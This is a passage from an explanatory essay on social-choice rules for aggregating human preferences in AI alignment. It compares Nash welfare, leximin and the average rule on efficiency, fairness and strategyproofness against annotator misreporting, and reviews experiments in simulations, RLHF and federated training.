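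Now suppose listener 5 claims to like rock and news. Jazz and news are then in equivalent positions and must get equal time. But replacing them with pop and rock would help listener 1 and, according to the reports, hurt nobody. An efficient rule therefore plays only pop and rock, the two stations listener 5 really likes. Under Nash welfare, for example, listener 5's utility rises from 0.87 to 1.

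With six users, the result holds even for rules that favour some users or options over others. Brandl and colleagues found the proof by computer, and it uses 386 sets of preferences.

The main rules therefore each give up something:

| Rule | Efficient | Fair share for each user | Strategyproof | Strategyproof with exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
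| Worst-off (leximin) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Per-user Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The conditional utilitarian rule gives each user an equal share of the time and divides it among whichever of the options they like are most widely liked overall. The rule is strategyproof because approving an option can only draw other users' shares towards it. Hiding an option you like can therefore send their shares elsewhere, and approving one you dislike can attract shares to it.

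The loss in efficiency depends on the number of users. Aziz and colleagues prove that with five users, no other mixture could raise everybody's utility by more than about 8%. With 1,000 users, their bound allows another mixture to give everyone 3.7 times as much utility.

Leximin is efficient but ignores group size. Aziz and colleagues left open whether any efficient rule can both meet the weaker standard of strategyproofness and give like-minded groups a proportional share.

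### Free-riding under Nash welfare

The simplest way to gain under Nash welfare is to hide that you like a popular option and let others support it. Suppose listener 5 actually likes rock and news, and everyone else's tastes are as in the table. Nash welfare gives pop 60% of the time and rock 40%, so listener 2, who likes pop and jazz, gets 0.6. If listener 2 claims to like only jazz, pop and jazz each get a third of the time, and rock and news each get a sixth. Listener 2's true utility rises to 0.67, while listener 1, who likes only pop, drops from 0.6 to 0.33.

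Each listener in effect controls a fifth of the time. The misreport moves listener 2's fifth from pop to jazz, while listeners 1 and 3 keep pop on the air for a third of the day. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the same misreport would lower listener 2's utility from 0.7 to 0.6, because pop would lose its lead in approvals and listener 3 would divide their fifth between pop and news.

Excluding listener 2 from pop would remove the gain here. But Aziz and colleagues show that, under Nash welfare, a user can gain even with exclusion by claiming to like more options than they do. In their example, which has 36 users and four options (a, b, c and d), one user who likes only a claims to like b as well, and a's share rises from 41.64% to 41.80%. Exclusion can't prevent this, because the user never claims to dislike a.

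This is also a less obvious form of free-riding. About a quarter of the misreporting user's own share now goes to b instead of a. The extra support for b reduces the time for c and d. Another 14 users like a and either c or d, and as c and d get less time, more of those users' shares goes to a. As a result, a gains slightly more from them than it lost from the misreporting user.

The gain is tiny, and finding it required knowing everyone's preferences. Groups can gain more this way. In a second example, with 860 users, 44 of the 45 who like only *a* also claim to like *b*, which raises *a*'s share from 45% to 50%.

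Aziz and colleagues report that any rule fails the weaker standard if it maximises a sum in which each extra unit of utility counts for less the more a user already has, so this weakness isn't specific to the logarithm. The average rule and leximin, the two extremes of this family, both meet the standard.

### Strategic feedback in RLHF

The average rule no longer protects against misreporting once people can report how much they like an option. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two replies. One annotator cares only about a reply's first feature and the other only about its second. The first reply scores 0.5 on both features, and the second scores 0.75 on the first feature and 0 on the second. If both annotators report honestly, the average rule picks the first reply and each gets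 0.5. If the annotator who cares about the first feature pretends to dislike the second feature, the rule picks the second reply, which gives that annotator 0.75 and the other 0. A similar example shows that an annotator can also gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF.

An annotator with a mild preference can exaggerate it in comparison data by picking the side they favor every time, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates a stronger preference when choices are more consistent.

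Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one dishonest annotator among k drives average utility almost to zero by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. This works because the other annotators' preferences in the example are so weak that, combined, they are only as strong as the strongest preference one person may report. A single annotator couldn't do this to a large group with strong preferences.

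Methods that prevent all manipulation, called strategyproof, can do just as badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any such method delivers in the worst case at most 1/k of the best achievable average utility. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and one compromise is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The compromise is the best choice, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting, implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. A method that follows one person picks that person's favourite and delivers about a tenth of the possible average. A method limited to two options may exclude the compromise. A version of the theorem for lotteries extends the result to methods that use chance.

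Their own method avoids this limit by making further assumptions. It estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature of a reply, then uses the median weight instead of the mean. Suppose three annotators weigh brevity at −1, 0.2 and 0.5. If the third claims a weight of 50, the mean jumps from −0.1 to 16.4, but the median stays at 0.2.

This works only if the system can adjust each feature separately, for example by making replies shorter without making them colder. Annotators can still gain a little because the weights are estimates, but the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator. One part of the bound on lost average utility also grows in proportion to the number of annotators. To keep that part constant, a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each.

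The guarantee of a high average also relies on the median approaching the mean as annotators are added. That is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. In the earlier example with values of 1 and −10, the mean is −2.3, but the median would be 1 however many annotators there were. The median stops people from exaggerating because it ignores how strong their preferences are, but this means it also ignores a minority that really does have more at stake.

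### Charging for influence

An earlier proposal used payments. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asks annotators to give each reply a probability instead of picking one. In its example, one annotator favors 60% and 40% for two replies, and all the others favor 20% and 80%. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each reply and rescales these to total 100%. Honest reports produce 33% and 67%. If the first annotator instead reports 87% and 13%, the result moves to exactly the 60% and 40% they favor, no matter how many others there are.

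Their solution is to charge each annotator for the harm that annotator's report does to the others. The rule chooses the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Each annotator pays the others' total distance from that result, minus the smallest total the others could have had without that annotator.

If distance is the squared difference in the first reply's probability, the result is the average report. Say two annotators report 0.2, and a third believes 0.6. If the third is honest, the result is 0.33. Its distance from their belief is 0.071 and they are charged 0.036, for a total of 0.107. If they report 1 instead, the result is 0.47. The distance falls to 0.018, but the charge rises to 0.142, so they do worse, with a total of 0.160. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is always the best strategy under this scheme.

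The proof assumes that annotators care only about the charge and how far the result is from their own view, and that both are measured on the same scale. In practice, someone who barely notices the charge could still gain by exaggerating. The developer also needs the power to charge people. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could do this through taxes, or a company by adjusting annotators' pay. Their experiments tested reward models on text summaries but did not test the payment scheme.

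### How serious the threat is

Paid annotators may have little reason to manipulate a model. Some will never use it, and annotators may not know how the developer combines their answers or how others answered. They may care more about finishing quickly or giving the answers they think the company wants. Those motives also distort the data, but a strategyproof rule wouldn't remove them.

Under some rules, a user gains less from misreporting when there are more users. Suppose one majority user in the 70/30 example reports that M is worth 0.5 instead of 0.6. Under Nash welfare, that user gains about 0.001, and the gain would be roughly a hundred times smaller with 10,000 users. Under the worst-off rule, the same misreport raises their utility from 0.60 to 0.64 even among a million users, because the rule responds to whoever seems worst off. MaxMin-RLHF reduces this risk by pooling annotators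 into groups, so one person would have to shift a whole group's reward model to change the outcome.

Coordinated campaigns are a more realistic danger, especially when volunteers rate replies on a contested subject or residents vote on projects near their homes. Strategyproofness guarantees only that no one gains by misreporting alone. Aziz and colleagues note that even when users simply like or dislike each option, no efficient rule can prevent groups from gaining by misreporting together.

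These proofs show that people can gain by misreporting, but not how often they try. A developer could test this by telling a random half of the annotators how their answers will affect the shared model. If the majority is strategic, the informed half should rate M lower than the other half does and rate X the same. Carelessness would instead add noise to the ratings of both.

The developer could also ask people to choose replies that only they will receive, which removes the reason to misreport. It could then compare those choices with the same people's answers for the shared model, and run the aggregation rule on both sets to see whether any misreporting changes the result. The test should include people who care about the outcome, because paid annotators with no stake in it might answer honestly under any rule.

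## What each objective gains and costs in experiments

No rule can beat the average rule on average utility, because the average rule maximises it. Supporters of other rules have to show that their rules lose little average utility and that the right people gain. In the 70/30 example, the Nash mixture lowers average utility by 11% and raises each minority user's utility from 0 to 0.45, but those utilities are invented. Researchers can measure these gains and losses in other populations by running two or more objectives on the same data, although most who do so simulate the population too.

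### Ten users and ten options

Ahmed and Ghasemi ran the most detailed comparison that includes Nash welfare as an objective. They simulated 10 users and 10 options and averaged the results over 30 runs. Each user's favourite beat every other option at a rate drawn at random between 60% and 100%. They score an option by how often a user picks it over their favourite, scaled so that the favourite scores 1. Any other option scores between 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 on average.

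Two of the methods, Fair-ETC and Fair-ε-Greedy, aim for the mixture with the highest Nash welfare. Fair-ETC stops testing options once it has learned the scores, while Fair-ε-Greedy occasionally tests them throughout. The average rule uses the same two algorithms to maximise the total score, and the table shows the better of the two results on each measure. The last method plays a randomly chosen user's favourite option, as random dictatorship does.

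| Measure | Fair-ETC | Fair-ε-Greedy | Average rule | Random user's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off user's total | 70,546 | 71,798 | 47,101 | 73,568 |
| Average total | 110,179 | 109,633 | 113,473 | 100,076 |
| Geometric mean | 107,370 | 106,950 | 103,756 | 98,668 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.118 | 0.116 | 0.200 | 0.088 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone gets the same total to nearly 1 when one user gets everything.

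Compared with the average rule, Fair-ETC gives the worst-off user about 50% more and lowers the average by about 3%. The gain for the worst-off user is far outside the margin of error. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlap, so the size of the drop in the average is less certain.

Playing a random user's favourite had the best result for the worst-off user, though its lead over Fair-ETC is within the margin of error. It also had the lowest average, 12% below the average rule, because it ignores compromises. Fair-ETC offers a good trade-off between these two methods. Compared with the average rule, it loses 25% of the gap between them on the average but gains 89% of the gap for the worst-off user.

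But fairness should require little sacrifice in this population, because the users' preferences are independent and with ten options there is often one that most people don't mind. Unlike the minority in the 70/30 example, nobody belongs to a faction that gets nothing from what the others want.

Ahmed and Ghasemi also ran a version in which 50% or 70% of the ten users had the same favourite. As this majority grew, the average rule increasingly favoured it, and the worst-off user did worse. The Nash methods kept the worst-off user's total high and inequality low, and this time they also beat the random favourite. However, the minority's members had unrelated tastes, and their favourites only had to differ from the majority's, so they could still get something from the majority's choice. A minority with shared tastes that gets nothing from that choice would be a harder test.

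Ahmed and Ghasemi's last dataset contains 5,000 people's real rankings of 10 kinds of sushi. They merged the people into 5 or 10 clusters with similar rankings and treated each cluster as one user. With 5 clusters, the Nash methods did best for the worst-off cluster and had the lowest inequality. With 10 clusters, the random favourite did slightly better on both measures, but its Nash welfare was much further below the best possible value.

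Merging people into clusters can hide those who do badly and also changes what the scores mean. If 30% of a cluster prefers tuna to the cluster's favourite, tuna scores 0.6, even if the other 70% hate it. Ahmed and Ghasemi also rounded every split between 40% and 60% to whichever of those two values was nearer, so an option that 49% of a cluster prefers to its favourite scores 0.80 instead of 0.98.

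*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) found a similarly favorable trade-off among simulated agents that harvest apples in a game. Selecting the learning method by total harvest produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. Selecting it by Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples, 4% fewer, and a Nash welfare of 270. But in another game, choosing settings by Nash welfare made the agents equal by cutting their harvest to what a standard training method achieves, which the paper calls the metric's failure mode. The paper's version of Nash welfare includes an offset of 5, so an agent with nothing does not reduce the product to 0. In the first game, one setting chosen by this measure produced 1,710 apples but left an agent with nothing.

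### Few tests on language models

Few language-model experiments compare Nash welfare with other objectives. Nguyen and colleagues tested the Nash-inspired term in TriAlign by removing it, but it was only one part of a larger objective. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) appears to report the only test in which people rated the text that each objective selected.

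Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft. The average rule, Nash welfare and the worst-off rule each selected a draft based on these predictions, and the members rated the selected drafts on a seven-point scale.

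No rule came out ahead on its own measure, although each should have. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, the average rule's statements did better for the least satisfied member than the worst-off rule's did, the opposite of the expected result.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three objectives favour similar statements, because even the average rule raised the lowest ratings. This is plausible because the model wrote every draft to win the whole group's agreement. Prediction errors may also have hurt the worst-off rule, which relies on the lowest predicted rating in the group. That rating may be the lowest only because the reward model misjudged that person. A current model might predict ratings better than one from 2022, so this result doesn't show that the objectives always favour similar statements.

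Other comparisons on language models leave out Nash welfare. The tests of MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF, for example, covered versions of the worst-off rule. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four ways to combine the preferences of different countries in federated training, where each group keeps its data on its own computers and sends only reward scores to a central server. The server took the average, lowest or highest score, or used an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far.

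The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, to predict how people in each country would answer 2,554 survey questions. The table shows one set of results for ranking the possible answers. Each answer in the right position adds to the score, and higher positions add more.

| Rule for combining rewards | Average score | Worst-served country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
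| Lowest | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Highest | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

In these results, the plain average did best for the worst-served country and taking the lowest reward did worst, although Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule best protects the worst-served group. One passage gives the adaptive rule's score for the worst-served country as 0.61, but that figure matches the rule's average in the table. The paper gives no margins of error, so differences this small may be noise.

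The adaptive rule also becomes the plain average whenever the fairness index reaches 0.9. In predicting the share of people who choose each answer, the index was about 0.99 under the paper's recommended rewards, and the two rules had nearly identical results. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that this survey may make it unusually easy to satisfy every group.

### Preventing harm to individuals

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, looked at individuals instead of groups. They took 2,387 annotators' real choices between chatbot replies from Zhang and colleagues' dataset. They fitted a utility function to each annotator's choices and calculated how each would fare under the average rule, RLHF and random dictatorship. They measured utility relative to what a person would get if a coin toss decided between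 each pair of replies.

Under all three rules, some annotators did worse than under the coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues then maximised average utility subject to a floor on each annotator's utility. This limited the harm, but the average fell further as they raised the floor. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of annotators. Random dictatorship spread utility most evenly when people's choices were highly consistent.

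The experiments didn't test Nash welfare, and it would be hard to apply because their utility scale sets zero at a coin toss. If two annotators have exactly opposite preferences, any outcome that one prefers to a coin toss is worse than a coin toss for the other, so no outcome could give both a utility above zero.

### Deciding whose feedback to collect

A welfare objective can also guide data collection. Human labels are expensive, so a developer may buy them for some comparisons and use an AI model to predict the rest, but the predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines each person's utility as the accuracy of the labels that represent their preferences. Its method, WAPA, repeatedly buys the human label with the largest expected welfare gain. The paper's welfare functions belong to the power-mean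 family introduced earlier, in which a = 1 gives the average rule and a = 0 gives Nash welfare.

The main experiments compare a = 1 with a = −5, which gives more weight to people with low utility. The a = −5 setting also doubles the weight of a priority group, a randomly chosen 10% of the population. The people are synthetic personas with synthetic preferences. The next table gives label accuracy for the African personas when human labels cover 20% of the comparisons. Accuracy here is 100% minus the average squared error of the predicted preferences.

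| Method | All personas | Worst-represented 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Random selection | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| WAPA, a = 1, equal weights | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| WAPA, a = −5, priority group doubled | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The extra weight helps the priority group by four points and hurts everyone else only slightly. The value of a matters much less. With equal weights, changing a from 1 to −5 raised accuracy for the worst-represented 10% by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across four collections of personas.

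Ding and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on the labels and tested how well it predicted preferences. In the two collections where they varied the welfare settings, results for familiar personas differed by at most 0.13 points on every measure. WAPA's lead over random selection was at least 0.37 points. Thirteen people who ranked the trained models' replies by how well they suited a persona also preferred WAPA to random selection, but they didn't compare different values of a.

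Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to every utility before applying the formula, which shifts the zero point and helps explain why a had so little effect. Without human labels, the worst-represented African personas have a utility of about 0.77 and the average persona has 0.82. With 0.5 added to both, a = −5 gives a small gain for the worst-represented personas about 25% more weight than the same gain for the average persona. Nash welfare would give it only 4% more weight, so the labels collected under Nash welfare would probably have been nearly the same as under the average rule.

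### What the scores can show

A method tends to win when it is scored on the objective it maximises. In Ahmed and Ghasemi's table, the Nash methods have the highest geometric mean and the average rule has the highest average, which mostly confirms that the algorithms work. Blair and Larson test whether any group would break away from their Nash lottery, but this test has the same weakness, because the theory guarantees that the lottery will pass. The worst-off user's total is better evidence, since none of Ahmed and Ghasemi's methods maximised it.

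Some papers report Nash welfare for methods that optimize something else. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), the paper's own training method had the highest Nash welfare in all 16 settings and the best result for the worst-off user in 15. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports that its method does well on average welfare, worst-off welfare and Nash welfare. A method that learns preferences more accurately can improve every score at once, so these results don't show what is lost by choosing one objective over another. Favoring the worst-off also doesn't always produce the most equal outcome. In *Policy Aggregation* (2024), the worst-off rule and the average rule both did worse than four other rules on the Gini index, which measures inequality, and on Nash welfare.

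The papers also define "worst-off" differently, so readers can't compare the gains directly. It is one simulated user for Ahmed and Ghasemi, one country for Srewa and colleagues, the lowest 10% of personas for Ding and colleagues, and the lowest 30% of users in the robotics paper.

Percentages and Gini coefficients also depend on the zero point. Adding 1 to every utility in the 70/30 example reduces the Nash mixture's loss in average utility from 11% to 4%. It also lowers the Gini coefficient of X from 0.30 to 0.12, although nobody's gains or losses have changed. The 3% loss and 50% gain in Ahmed and Ghasemi's simulations depend on the zero point in the same way. The 25% and 89% figures don't change if everyone's score rises by the same amount, because they compare differences.

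A measure of equality can also be high when everybody is badly served. Srewa and colleagues' fairness index is 1 if all countries get the same score, however low. In one set of runs, all four rules had an index of 1, although the model matched a country's full ranking of the answers only about 30% of the time.

The larger problem is that experiments usually use models in place of people. In Srewa and colleagues' experiment, the same models supplied both each country's rewards and the answers used to score the result. If such a model misrepresents a group's preferences, training can increase the model's rewards but leave the group dissatisfied, and the scores won't show it.

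### A decisive test

A better experiment would recruit one large sample to state their preferences and a second sample from the same population to judge the results. The first sample would also choose between gambles that include "no reply" as an outcome, which would give each person's utilities a meaningful zero. The researchers would choose prompts on which the rules recommend clearly different replies, since Bakker and colleagues may have found no difference only because every rule selected similar statements. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) looks for such cases, where the Nash product and the utilitarian sum favor different options.

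The researchers would then train four models from the same starting point on the same data, one each with the average rule, the worst-off rule, per-user Nash welfare and random dictatorship. Each person in the second sample would use one of the models, without knowing which, and rate its replies on the scale the first sample used.

Asking people which formula they prefer would be a poor substitute. In *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021), participants chose sets of projects fairly consistently when the rule was a sum but inconsistently when it was a product. The paper attributes this partly to the product's complexity.

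Such a test needs many people. If utilities were as in the 70/30 example and each person rated one reply without error, about 370 people per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop in the average from 0.70 to 0.625. Detecting a drop of 0.02, close to the 3% in Ahmed and Ghasemi's simulations, would take about 5,200 per model. Identifying the worst-served 10% would also require many ratings from each person, because a single bad reply may be bad luck.

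If the worst-served 10% did no better with the Nash model than with the average model, the choice between the two rules would matter less in practice than in theory. If they gained as much as the worst-off user did in the simulations, defenders of the average rule would have to explain why avoiding a loss of a few per cent matters more than that gain.
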